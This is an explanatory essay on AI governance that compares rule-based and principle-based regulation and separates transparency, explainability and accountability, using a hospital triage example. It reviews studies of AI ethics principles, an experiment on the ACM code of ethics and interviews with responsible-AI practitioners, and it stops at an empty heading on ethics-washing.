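# Principles or rules for governing AI, and how duties of transparency, explainability and accountability work in practice

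## Rules, principles and what transparency duties ask for

Governments, standards bodies and companies have written many requirements for artificial intelligence, which vary widely in how specific they are. Some state broad values, such as that AI systems should be transparent and fair. Others set duties that a clerk could check, such as publishing a particular ratio on a website once a year. Lawyers and social scientists argued about whether to use broad principles or detailed rules for road traffic, accounting, banking and nursing home inspections long before anyone applied the question to AI. AI makes the choice harder because the technology changes quickly and the people who build it usually know more about it than the people who regulate it. Transparency illustrates the problem, because the word alone doesn't specify who has to disclose something or to whom.

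### One duty, written three ways

Take a hospital emergency department that uses AI software to rank arriving patients by urgency. The company that developed the software is its *provider*. The hospital, which uses the software in its own work, is the *deployer*. Suppose a legislature wants patients to know about the software. It could write any of these:

- "Hospitals should be open with patients about their use of AI." This is a *principle*. It states an aim or a value and leaves the hospital to work out what conduct meets it.
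- "A hospital must take reasonable care to inform patients when AI affects how long they wait." This is an *open-ended standard*, a legal test whose content judges or officials settle case by case, usually after the event. It lies near the principle end of the range.
- "Before the software ranks a patient, the hospital must show the patient a notice that names the software and gives the telephone number of a person who can review the ranking. Each January the hospital must publish the share of rankings that its staff changed." This is a *rule*. The hospital can read off in advance what it has to do.

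(A *technical standard* is something else again: a detailed specification written by a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization, and voluntary unless a law gives it effect. Lawyers tend to mean the open-ended test when they say "standard", and engineers the specification.)

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares rules with principles for regulating frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The hospital example illustrates much of what the paper lists. Under the rule, the managers know before they open the doors whether their notice is good enough, and an inspector only has to look for the notice and the January figure. Under the principle, the inspector has to judge the hospital's openness as a whole, defend that judgment if the hospital objects, and start afresh at the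 next hospital. This costs more and leaves more room for arbitrary or biased decisions.

But whoever drafts the rule must already know what good conduct looks like, and will often draw the line in the wrong place. A rule is over-inclusive when it catches conduct that does no harm and under-inclusive when it misses conduct that does. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour forbids 75 on an empty motorway and permits 69 in fog. Schuett and colleagues think that principles usually escape both faults, which seems right only if whoever applies the principle judges well. Rules also go out of date. The notice duty above covers software that "ranks" patients, so a hospital that switched to a chatbot that only advises the nurse could argue that the duty no longer applied.

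Rules can also encourage bad behaviour. Firms may follow the wording and ignore the purpose, or hunt for loopholes. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which the company fitted cars with software that cut emissions during the official test and let them rise on the road. Principles distort behaviour too, because nervous firms do more than they need to and bold ones do less. For AI safety, though, Schuett and colleagues seem to give most weight to the argument that principles leave more reason to innovate. A developer legally required to use one particular training method gains little by looking for a better one, whereas a developer required to make its system safe has some reason to look. But this moves part of the responsibility for getting things right from the legislature to the firm, and it may become unclear who answers for a failure.

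### Settling the details early or late

Whether the law uses rules or standards, somebody has to work out what good conduct is. The Harvard legal scholar Louis Kaplow gives the economic version of the argument in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), distinguishing the two by when this work is done. Under a rule, the lawmaker does it once, before anyone acts. Under an open-ended standard, each regulated firm does it when deciding how to behave, and an adjudicator does it again when judging what the firm did. Rules therefore cost more to create and less to apply.

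Some invented figures make the consequence plain. Say a rule costs 10 million to write and 1,000 to apply in each case, while a standard costs 1 million to write and 10,000 per case. With *n* cases the totals are

- rule: 10,000,000 + 1,000*n*
- standard: 1,000,000 + 10,000*n*

The rule and the standard cost the same when 9,000*n* = 9,000,000, which is at 1,000 cases. The standard is cheaper only below that number. At 5,000 cases, the rule costs a total of 15 million and the standard 51 million.

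If the technology changes so that the lawmaker has to write the rule five times over the same period, at 10 million each time, while the standard stays the same, the rule costs 50,000,000 + 1,000*n*. The break-even point moves to 49,000,000 ÷ 9,000, or about 5,400 cases. At 5,000 cases the standard is now slightly cheaper (51 million against 55 million). Fast change is therefore an argument for standards, but enough cases can outweigh it. A duty on the handful of companies that train frontier models will produce few cases and face constant change, so on this reasoning it should start as an open-ended standard. A duty on every hospital or employer that buys AI software looks much more like traffic law, where the number of cases justifies a detailed rule.

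The sums leave out mistakes, such as a rule that requires the wrong thing, and these may matter more than drafting costs. The sums also leave out how well people know the law. Kaplow argues that conduct is more likely to follow a rule announced in advance than a standard whose content is settled only after people have acted. This counts in favour of rules even where cases are few.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) also distinguishes between how finely a law separates kinds of behaviour and whether that detail is supplied before or after people act. The phrase "detailed rules" blurs the two. "No hospital may use AI to rank patients" is a rule in the full sense because it is settled in advance, but it is very crude. A court applying "reasonable care" might afterwards weigh twenty features of one hospital's conduct. A call for "more detail" in AI law could therefore mean finer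 distinctions or earlier answers, and a legislature can supply either without the other.

### Do rules make the law more certain?

The strongest argument for rules is that they provide certainty, and there is some unusually direct evidence on this from nursing homes. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) compared nursing home inspection in Australia and the United States, and reported that inspectors were more consistent in the country with the vaguer law.

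Australia adopted 31 broad standards for nursing homes in 1987, including one that required a "homelike environment" and another on respect for residents' dignity. The Braithwaites admit that these standards embarrassed them at the time and that they doubted anyone could rate them consistently. To find out, they placed an experienced independent rater in each home alongside the government's team of two or three inspectors, with instructions not to discuss the standards. The sample was a quota of 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria, of which one refused. Each side rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. Agreement between the rater and the team on the homes' total scores, before they compared notes, was 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. They gave exactly the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88 percent of homes.

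American inspectors worked with far more law. By 1986 there were over 500 federal standards. A reform that year cut them to 357, and legislation in 1987 added many new ones. With state regulations on top, most inspectors were checking more than a thousand requirements. The Braithwaites collected three studies in which two teams had inspected the same American homes:

| Where | Homes | Time between the two inspections | Agreement on faults |
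|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin (published 1982) | 20 | about 30 days on average | 8% of all the faults cited |
| Mainly New York and Massachusetts (1985) | 13 | none, both teams present together | 58% of all the faults cited |
| Tennessee (1987) | 21 | one day | 25% of the regulations cited by the official team |

These percentages and the Australian 0.93 measure different things, so 93 should not be compared with 8. The Australian figure compares total scores, in which disagreements on single standards can cancel out. The American percentages count only faults that at least one team wrote down, and so ignore everything that both teams passed. They also vary a great deal, and the best one comes from the only study with both teams in the building together. Braithwaite and Braithwaite answer some of these objections. If homes had fixed their problems between visits, the later team should have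 found fewer faults, yet in Wisconsin and Tennessee it found more. In Australia, agreement was no lower on failures than on passes, and on 12 of the 31 standards fewer than half the homes passed. They acknowledge that all the studies have considerable deficiencies. The gap is probably real, but its size is unknown.

The finding is believable because the study explains how it comes about, drawing on observation of 103 inspections in the two countries. Nobody can hold a thousand requirements in mind. The American inspectors formed a general impression of what was wrong in a home, then looked for a regulation to cite. One said that they used a tenth of the regulations repeatedly and never used most of them. The same problem could produce one citation, three or none, depending on how hard they searched. Lawmakers had meant the long list to limit inspectors' discretion, but it gave them more.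 Australian teams had only 31 standards, so they could and did discuss the evidence on each one together, and they then had to justify their ratings to the home's managers.

Rules also changed what the homes did. Where inspectors counted attendance at activities, staff had a reason to wheel in sleeping residents to raise the count. A Chicago inspector found a home breaking a rule that barred a man and a woman in adjoining rooms from sharing a toilet. Neither resident could use the toilet, and moving either would have caused distress, so he let it pass and warned the managers that a colleague might not.

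The American requirements were both narrower and far more numerous than the Australian ones, and the effects of these two differences are hard to separate, so the comparison doesn't quite establish that vague law is more certain than precise law. In an earlier Wisconsin pilot, professionals who rated nursing homes on just 11 criteria reached a reliability of 0.78, which suggests that the number of requirements matters and that a short list of precise rules might work well. Training and inspection time also supported the Australian result: 93 percent of the directors of nursing had attended a course on the standards, and the inspectors spent an average of 6.5 hours in each home. The data showed consistency within each of two states, but the Braithwaites suspected serious inconsistency between states.

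Agreement between inspectors also doesn't guarantee the certainty that firms want, which *Certainty and Discretion in New Zealand Regulation* defines as being able to predict how an agency will apply and enforce a regulation. Two inspectors could agree perfectly about a home whose manager had no idea what they would decide. The Braithwaites' closest test of this is a survey of 410 directors of nursing, whose ratings of their own homes matched the inspectors' 92 percent of the time on average. But the directors gave those ratings shortly after an inspection, so the survey is weak evidence about whether they could have predicted the inspectors' ratings. For AI, the safest lesson is that adding precise requirements makes the law more predictable only until there are more requirements than anyone can check.

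### Principles in practice: the case of British banking

In the 2000s, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated banks and insurers, wanted to rely less on its rulebook and more on its eleven Principles for Business. These required firms, for instance, to act with integrity and to treat customers fairly. Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, examined the policy in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* as the financial crisis was breaking. Black (2008) warned that the approach could produce the opposite of what its supporters hoped for. Principles are supposed to let firms find their own ways of complying, but a firm that cannot tell what the enforcers will accept may play safe and do what everybody else does. Regulators can also become timid, particularly when politicians have little appetite for tough enforcement.

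Principles also demand a lot of firms' internal compliance departments, which research had found to be the least developed part of their control systems. They also depend on trust, because the regulator has to believe that firms are aiming for more than the minimum, and firms have to believe that the regulator won't punish them in hindsight for a reasonable interpretation of a principle. Black thought that working with principles could build this trust, but that the approach wouldn't work unless some trust already existed.

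She did not conclude that detailed rules were the solution. Even under the new policy, the FSA's handbook ran to several thousand pages. She favoured a tiered design, in which rules give principles definite content in some areas and principles catch firms that exploit gaps between rules. The crisis badly damaged the reputation of the principles-based approach. Black (2010) traced this history in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* and observed that detailed rules "did not fare much better".

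Black links principles to a further technique, *management-based regulation*. The law makes a firm write, publish or follow its own procedures for managing risk, and the regulator looks at whether those procedures can deliver the result it wants. This technique deserves a separate label from principle-based regulation, although some scholars treat the two as the same, because a management-based duty can set very precise requirements for paperwork and almost none for substance. For example, "Publish a plan for managing severe risks by 1 January" is a rule about publishing, but it may let the firm alone decide what the plan has to achieve.

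The AI version of such a plan is the *safety framework*, a document in which a frontier developer publishes how it assesses and limits severe risks. In the policies that Schuett and colleagues describe, the company typically names the capabilities that would require extra safeguards, commits to testing for them, specifies the safeguards, and promises to pause if it cannot put them in place. A law could require a developer to have a document with those four parts without defining what level of danger is unacceptable.

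### Who should fill in the detail, and when

A legislature can choose a different level of detail for each requirement. Lawrence Cunningham (2007), in *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems" in Corporate Law*, disputed that a whole regulatory system could fairly be called rules-based or principles-based. Schuett and colleagues agree, and place each requirement separately on a range from abstract to specific. They then consider how specific it should be at each of three levels: legislation passed by a parliament, regulation issued by an agency, and voluntary technical standards. Each level adds detail to the one above. In a rule-based system, the legislation is fairly abstract, while the regulations and standards are specific. In a principle-based system, the regulations are abstract too, and even the standards add only a little detail.

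They set the upper limit on how specific a requirement should be by considering how well the risk is understood, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters and how far the firms' interests match the public's. They decide who should write the detail by considering which body has the expertise, how often the text will need changing and how hard that is, whose interests the body serves, and whether the level above can supervise it. The last two questions matter a good deal for technical standards because industry can dominate a standards committee. In the EU, a firm that follows an officially commissioned standard also gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities presume it has complied with the law behind the standard. Detail that a legislature leaves to such a committee can therefore have nearly the force of law.

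For frontier AI, they advise starting with binding principles, such as a requirement that developers reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties should closely monitor how developers comply, and governments should urgently build up their own expertise. As good practice becomes clear, more of the requirements should become rules. Transparency is an early exception, because they think it is already possible to specify the categories of information that developers should report about their models. Regulation can also move from rules to principles. American nuclear regulators started with specific requirements for power plants and moved towards principles from the 1990s, once it had become clear that the requirements could be burdensome without preventing serious accidents.

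The advice rests on seven assumptions, which Schuett and colleagues state openly:

- Nobody understands the risks of frontier AI well, and the risks are changing quickly.
- Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- Frontier developers are in the best position to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
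- Regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules.
- Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

They say a more rule-heavy approach may be better if some of these assumptions are wrong. They also admit that the assumption about incentives is awkward for their case. A company whose interests diverge from the public's will bend a principle to suit itself, but it will also game a rule, so the assumption supports close oversight without showing whether the requirement should be a rule or a principle. The assumption that developers can live with uncertainty depends on there being only a few, very rich companies at the frontier, so it doesn't support using principles for the hospital.

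The argument probably depends most on the claim that regulators can judge what they could not have written. This is plausible in general, since checking an argument is usually easier than producing it. But a regulator with little expertise and little information may not be able to do either, so the advice to build capacity is essential. The nursing-home evidence fits this reading, since broad standards worked in Australia with trained inspectors who spent hours in the building and had to defend every rating. A legislature that copies the broad wording without providing such inspectors has no reason to expect the same result.

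### Specific, binding and checked

Arguments about "strong" and "weak" AI regulation often mix up three properties of a requirement that vary independently in practice: how specific it is, whether it binds, and whether anyone checks compliance. Schuett and colleagues consider only specificity, expressly setting aside how binding a requirement is and how a regulator enforces it.

The FSA's principle about treating customers fairly was vague but legally binding, and it was backed by a supervisor. A technical standard can contain many pages of exact instructions, yet a company can legally stop following it unless a statute or contract requires it. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 also had no statute behind them. Some American nursing-home regulations were both precise and binding, but inspectors had forgotten them, and in some states nobody had cited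 them in living memory, or possibly ever.

The forgotten regulations show the risk of judging a law by its text, because anyone reading the statute book would have thought them the strictest. Checks also vary in how thorough they are. An inspector can confirm in a minute that the hospital published a figure in January. She can then go through the records to see whether the figure is true, and go further by asking whether patients understood the notice. Each step takes more work, and a duty that looks verified after the first may have changed nothing a patient would notice.

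### Transparency, explainability and accountability

People writing about AI use "transparency", "explainability" and "accountability" almost interchangeably. The easiest way to distinguish them is to ask who tells whom what, and what happens next.

*Transparency* means making information about an AI system, or about its maker's conduct, available to someone outside. When the hospital publishes the share of rankings that its staff overruled, it tells the public something about the system as a whole. The provider is also being transparent when it gives its test results, which are probably more technical, to the hospital. Transparency does not require anything further. The public may never read the hospital's figure, and the hospital may not have to answer anyone who does.

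*Explainability* is the possibility of giving a particular audience reasons it can understand for a system's outputs. A patient who has waited four hours wants to know why the software put her low on the list, which its overall error rate doesn't explain. The hospital might offer a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what would have had to differ in her data for the decision to change. For example, the software would have placed her in the urgent group if her oxygen reading had been 90 percent instead of 96. An engineer might prefer *feature attribution*, a method that divides the output among the inputs that produced it, such as age and blood pressure. That explanation could be accurate but meaningless to the patient, so a duty to explain is incomplete unless it names the audience. A provider may be able to explain a ranking and never do so. A hospital may also be transparent about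 using a system whose individual rankings nobody can explain.

*Accountability* is an arrangement in which an identified party must justify its conduct to another that can judge it and impose consequences. The hospital is accountable to a health regulator, for example, if the regulator can order it to defend its use of the software, reject the defence, and stop the use or levy a fine. This holds even if the exchange stays confidential. Publishing figures to a public that can't act on them isn't accountability, although it may lead to it if a journalist or a patients' group takes the figures to someone who can. The party must be identified because if the hospital blames the provider and the provider blames the hospital's settings, nobody has to answer to the patient, even if she has plenty of information and a good explanation.

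Each of these duties can take any of the forms described earlier. "Be accountable for your AI systems" is a principle. A rule might require the hospital to name a responsible doctor, who must answer a complaint in writing within thirty days.

The same distinctions help in comparing ethical principles with fundamental rights, a comparison that comes up whenever governments turn AI ethics into law, as the EU did in part with its AI Act. Principles and rights often use the same words, such as privacy, dignity and equal treatment. Both are *open-textured*, meaning that their wording doesn't settle every case in advance. Whether an AI system that infers a patient's mental state from her voice invades her privacy is as hard a question under a constitution as under a company's ethics code. But principles and rights differ in who interprets them and with what effect. A company interprets its own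 code and can revise it if it dislikes the result. A person who claims that a public authority has violated her right to privacy can go to a court, which hears both sides, gives reasons and can order a binding remedy. The court's judgment also guides later cases, so over the years a right as vague as any principle gathers a body of fairly definite law. This process takes time, money and somebody who is willing to sue and knows that the system was used on her, so a simple duty to tell people can matter more than its modest wording suggests.

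## Published AI ethics principles and what developers did with them

### The wave of 2016 to 2020

Between 2016 and 2020, companies, governments, professional bodies and campaign groups published so many sets of ethical principles for AI that researchers began to study them. The Partnership on AI, an alliance of technology companies and non-profit groups, issued its tenets in 2016, and Microsoft's chief executive published ten rules the same year. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018) lists 27 sets, from bodies as different as Sony, Google and Britain's House of Lords. Jessica Fjeld, who led one of the later surveys, recalled in an interview with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2020) that in early 2018 she seemed to hear of a new set every other day. She noticed the same words recurring but could not tell how similar the documents were.

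The AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, probably had the widest government backing of any set. Forty-two countries adopted them in May 2019, but they have no legal force. They state that AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, and be transparent, explainable, robust, secure and safe. They also state that the organisations and people behind AI should be accountable for how it works.

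In its transparency principle, the OECD asks developers and operators of AI to give "meaningful information" suited to the context. The information should let people understand AI systems in general, know when they are dealing with one, understand a result that affects them, and challenge a result that harms them. The principle therefore covers transparency, explainability and a basic form of accountability. The OECD left governments and companies to decide how much information is meaningful, and to whom.

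### Agreement on words

*Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) was the largest of the early surveys. It covered 84 documents, 88 percent of them published after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and Britain together accounted for 34, while no individual African or South American country had issued any, so claims of a global consensus call for some caution. Issuers wrote 24 of the documents for their own members or employees, and 13 documents didn't specify an audience.

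Jobin and colleagues identified eleven principles across 84 documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The other six principles each appeared in fewer than half of the documents, with sustainability in only 14 and solidarity in six.

Fjeld's team compared 36 documents and identified eight themes. Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics in AI through the practitioner's view*, list them as privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness, human control of technology, professional responsibility, and the promotion of human values. These themes clearly overlap with the Jobin list. Transparency ranks first in that list partly because the researchers counted explainability, disclosure and communication under the same heading.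 Thilo Hagendorff used a narrower category, "transparency, openness", in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) and found it in 15 documents, compared with 17 each for privacy and fairness.

The issuers also meant different things by transparency. Jobin and colleagues found that some wanted developers to disclose source code, while others wanted to know about the data, the evidence for using AI at all, the system's limitations, who was responsible for it, or how much money had gone into it. Most wanted transparency to reduce harm and improve systems, some wanted it for legal reasons or to win trust, and a few connected it with democracy. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of audits of AI systems, whereas private companies more often proposed technical solutions.

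A hospital could therefore count as transparent under at least one of these documents by publishing its triage software's code (which few patients can read), a leaflet on the software's limitations, or the price it paid.

The documents rarely defined responsibility or accountability. Different documents held a system's developer, its designer, an institution or the whole industry accountable, and the issuers disagreed about whether an AI system could itself be accountable. Some demands also conflicted. Collecting larger and more varied data may make a system less biased, but it is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. Jobin and colleagues concluded that the documents left it unclear which principle should take priority in such a conflict, who should enforce the principles, and how an organisation could comply.

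*(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) still describes software engineers who know AI ethics principles but have trouble applying them. It also notes that conflicts between principles are a familiar problem in applied ethics.

### Why principles might work for doctors and fail for developers

Several AI ethics documents closely resemble the four standard principles of medical ethics: respect for the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Medicine has used these principles for decades, so its experience offers some guide to what the AI versions might achieve. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the resemblance is misleading, because doctors work within institutions that put their principles into practice and AI developers mostly do not.

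Medicine and AI development differ in their aims. Doctors and patients broadly want the same thing, the patient's health, and doctors have legal duties to act in the patient's interest (*fiduciary duties*). A developer at a private company has no equivalent of a patient. The company's main fiduciary duties are to its shareholders, so anyone who wants to spend money on protecting the public has to win an argument against people who want to spend it elsewhere. Mittelstadt answers the objection that hospitals have budgets and drug companies want profits by arguing that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to either, and that AI had no comparable framework.

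Medicine also has a long history of mistakes to draw on. The American Medical Association's first code, written in 1847, was mainly concerned with doctors' professional conduct. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American research rules in the 1970s followed the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Such episodes gave the profession a fairly detailed idea of what a bad doctor does. AI developers come from many disciplines, work in large teams, and may never see the people their choices affect.

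Principles also have to be turned into conduct. Doctors seldom reason directly from "do no harm". They follow hospital policies and earlier cases, which ethics committees and professional boards have developed over many years. Methods for building values into software had mostly been tried in universities, where there is less commercial pressure. Mittelstadt also points out that people can agree on a principle and still derive different requirements from it. Suppose everyone agrees that triage software should be fair. One engineer takes this to mean that the software should make mistakes equally rarely for old and young patients, and another that both groups should wait equally long. If older patients are sicker on average, the software may be unable to do both. Somebody then has to choose and justify that choice separately, because agreeing that the software should be fair doesn't justify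 either version.

Finally, a negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, and an injured patient can sue. But the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest professional body in computing, can at most expel a member, who can go on writing software. Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with those who build facial recognition for the police. He also wanted AI ethicists to focus less on the conduct of individual engineers and more on the companies that employ them and those companies' business models.

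One response, in *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students*, is that the four medical principles come from a morality everybody shares, so they apply to recommendation systems and sentencing software as much as to surgery. This is probably true, but it doesn't answer most of Mittelstadt's argument. He doubts that principles will change what developers do without the right institutions, and he could still doubt this if he accepted that the values apply to them.

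Elizabeth Seger, a researcher on AI governance, defended principles more directly against this argument. She agreed that translating principles into rules is hard and that companies may use them for show. But she thought critics had noticed only that principles provide a starting point for rules, and had missed that they also shape a profession's culture. "Do no harm" is obvious to medical students and too broad to settle a dispute about assisted suicide, yet teachers repeat it because it affects how doctors see their job. Respect for autonomy, a less obvious principle, replaced an older attitude that the doctor knows best. Seger thought that "fairness" or "explainability" might similarly change an industry that mostly values speed and scale.

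Seger argued that culture matters even when there are rules, because no rulebook covers every decision and people comply half-heartedly with requirements they think are pointless. For example, when doctors have to obtain informed consent, one who believes in patient autonomy will check that the patient has understood the options, while one who believes that doctors know best will just get a signature. She therefore wanted binding rules supported by principles.

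Mittelstadt and Seger disagree less than their titles suggest, since both want regulation and neither expects principles to work alone. They differ over how much principles contribute. Seger's evidence comes mainly from medicine, where licensing boards and courts operated alongside the principles, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in doctors' attitudes came from stating the principle and how much from the threat of being sued. If principles do shape how people think about a problem, though, showing them to developers ought to have some effect on what the developers decide.

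### An experiment with the ACM code

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects developers' decisions. The ACM describes its code as a basis for ethical decision making, and had just revised it for the first time since 1992. The researchers recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course, who got extra credit, and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience, found through a survey company.

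Each participant read that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. A random half (34 students and 56 professionals) were told only that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others (29 students and 49 professionals) were told that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then read eleven vignettes in random order, and for each chose between two courses of action or answered that they were unsure. The researchers based most of the vignettes on questions that programmers had posted in an online forum, and adapted the rest from an earlier study of business students. Because people don't need a code to make easy decisions, the researchers favoured cases on which a pilot group had disagreed.

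The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any of the eleven vignettes, for students or for professionals. The researchers had tracked the students' use of the website, so they ran the analysis again without two students who had neither opened the full code nor stayed on the briefing page for thirty seconds. The result was the same. Two of the vignettes resembled real scandals, one at Volkswagen and the other a dispute over self-driving car technology that an engineer took from Waymo:

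| Participants who would... | Students with the code | Students without | Professionals with the code | Professionals without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| write software that evades a test | 5 of 29 | 7 of 34 | 21 of 49 | 21 of 56 |
| download company data to a personal drive to work at home | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 | 5 of 49 | 6 of 56 |

In the first row, two in five of the professionals were willing to write the cheating software, and the share was slightly higher among those who had seen the code of ethics. In the second row, almost everybody gave the cautious answer even without seeing the code, so it could change very little.

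The experiment makes a large effect of the code unlikely, but its groups were too small to rule out a modest one. By a rough calculation, if half of the participants without the code chose a given action, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the code changed that share by about 26 percentage points among professionals or 33 among students. The correction that the researchers rightly made for running many tests raises both figures. On one vignette about intellectual property, 71 percent of the professionals with the code chose the first option, against 50 percent of those without it. Given the number of comparisons, this difference could easily be chance, but the study would often have missed a real effect of that size. McNamara and colleagues tested each vignette separately, and a single test that combined each person's eleven answers might have been more sensitive.

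The choices were also hypothetical. People may behave better in a questionnaire than at work, where refusing an instruction can have consequences, although the willingness to cheat suggests that many participants weren't trying very hard to look good. The control group had been told that their employer cared about ethics, so the study compared a detailed code with a bare statement of good intentions. It can't show what happens when a company doesn't mention ethics. It is evidence against the idea that a longer and more careful text will by itself improve decisions.

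Students who remembered the Volkswagen scandal did answer differently. When the researchers asked afterwards about news stories, 19 students mentioned the case, and none of them had been willing to write the test-evading software. Twelve of the other 44 students had been willing (p = .013, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about once in 77 tries if remembering the case made no difference). McNamara and colleagues suggest that infamous examples might teach developers more than a code does. That fits Mittelstadt's account of how medicine learned, but students who follow such stories may have been more cautious to begin with. Only one professional mentioned the case, so the researchers couldn't repeat the comparison with professionals.

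Studies of codes in other fields have had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six that found fewer unethical decisions when a code was present and two that found no significant effect. In computing, Pant and colleagues describe a 2010 survey of 276 professionals, which found that having an ethics policy influenced how they judged some situations. McNamara and colleagues cite a 1996 study of computer misuse as evidence that codes have little effect, while Pant and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that codes influence conduct. Summaries of this literature therefore need checking against the original studies.

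A meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites may explain part of the disagreement. It found that simply having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. An effect appeared only where organisations had made the code part of their culture and actively enforced it. Participants in the ACM experiment had an unenforced code in a fictional company, so the null result is about what one would expect from this evidence. The meta-analysis also gives Seger's argument about culture some support, but only for companies that embed and enforce their codes.

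### Inside the companies

Whether companies do more is a question for people who work in them. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 practitioners, most of whom worked or had worked on "responsible AI" at technology companies. These are the people whom a company hires to put its principles into effect. They generally found their colleagues friendly to the idea. The difficulties came when ethics cost something, and Ali and colleagues trace them to how the companies organised work:

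- Product launches came first. An intervention that might delay a launch was at risk of going nowhere.
- Companies rewarded results that they could measure. An engineer can show that a new feature raised revenue, but it is much harder to show that a harm didn't happen.
- Managers reorganised teams often. Ethics staff had little formal power and relied on knowing whom to persuade, and each reorganisation broke up those relationships.

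As a result, individuals who objected did so at their own risk, and people from marginalised groups had the most to lose. Ali and colleagues call the problem *decoupling*, a sociological term for a gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily practice, or between that practice and its intended results. This can happen even when a company sincerely adopts a principle and hires someone to apply it, because it may never change the incentives of the engineers that person has to convince. Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), which summarises the study's findings for policymakers, argues that regulation could give executives a reason to make ethics a priority and protect the staff who raise it.

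A broader group of 40 developers of AI and data-science systems, from various industries and countries, gave interviews in 2022 about their own power to act. The interviewer asked 37 of them whether they could pause a project or take part of a system out of use while someone investigated a possible harm. Seventeen said yes, thirteen said they could only take the matter to a manager, and seven said no. Seven of the 40 knew of cases in which developers had stopped a project for ethical reasons. So some developers do have power to act, although the interviewees thought they had much less authority once a system was in use. They also thought junior staff should raise a problem and leave the decision to others.

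Ten of the developers thought it technically impossible to build principles such as fairness and explainability into an algorithm, and seven thought it possible. Another seventeen said that some principles were easier to build in than others, but that all of them would first need a concrete definition, because a developer has to turn a principle into a number before adjusting the system to meet it. In practice, developers often supplied the definition themselves. One described measuring safety and fairness separately and then settling on a balance between them. Mittelstadt said that principles leave this choice open, and here an engineer was making it as though it were a technical setting. Several developers worried that decisions affecting all of society were being left to them.

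Engineers in a more recent study were more pessimistic. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), Alessia Vlasceanu interviewed engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. They named problems such as unfair automated decisions and systems that nobody could explain, and described safeguards they would have liked to add. Deadlines, box-ticking procedures and rewards for speed hindered them, and raising a concern could damage a career. Vlasceanu and her supervisor Caroline Jay call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". They use the term "compliance theatre" for firms signalling a commitment without consistently acting on it. They want regulators to check whether firms follow safeguards in practice, because paperwork alone won't show it.

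The Manchester findings do not necessarily conflict with the accounts of the seventeen developers who said they could halt a project. A developer can have permission to stop a project and still face negative consequences for doing so. The two groups also differed in ways that could explain the contrast, such as seniority and industry.

Companies that only use AI seem to have a similar difficulty. Checkpoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don't Always Change Behaviour* (2026) reports on interviews that the UK's Institute of Business Ethics and the training company Acteon held with senior leaders. Some leaders recognised that they had no clear way to verify how their employees were using AI. Without one, a company can't know whether its principles work.

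Interviews like these are good evidence that certain obstacles exist and of how they operate. A questionnaire about "barriers", for example, would probably have missed the effect of reorganisations. But the interviews are poor evidence of how common the obstacles are. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to obtain their 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the most tightly controlled companies may be missing. People who agree to talk about ethics may also be unusually interested in it or frustrated by it. An ethics specialist who lost an argument will tend to blame the organisation, perhaps correctly, while the product manager who won it might say the specialist's case was weak. The studies show that principles fell short of their stated aims, but none compared companies that had principles with similar companies that had none,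 so the principles may still have had some smaller effect.

Job advertisements and titles are another source of evidence. Deb Donig, a fellow of the non-profit All Tech Is Human, has tracked jobs in what it calls responsible technology. According to Donig, in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, roles centred on ethics, such as AI ethicist or algorithmic auditor, fell from 58 percent of those jobs in 2021 to 8 percent in 2025, while roles concerned with compliance and regulatory requirements grew to dominate the field. Donig thinks the field has largely evaporated. But these figures are shares, which can fall because other jobs multiply. The shift may also mean that companies began hiring people to handle legal compliance once there were laws to comply with. That
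 would still be a loss for ethics as an occupation, but it is not obviously worse for the public.

### The charge of ethics-washing

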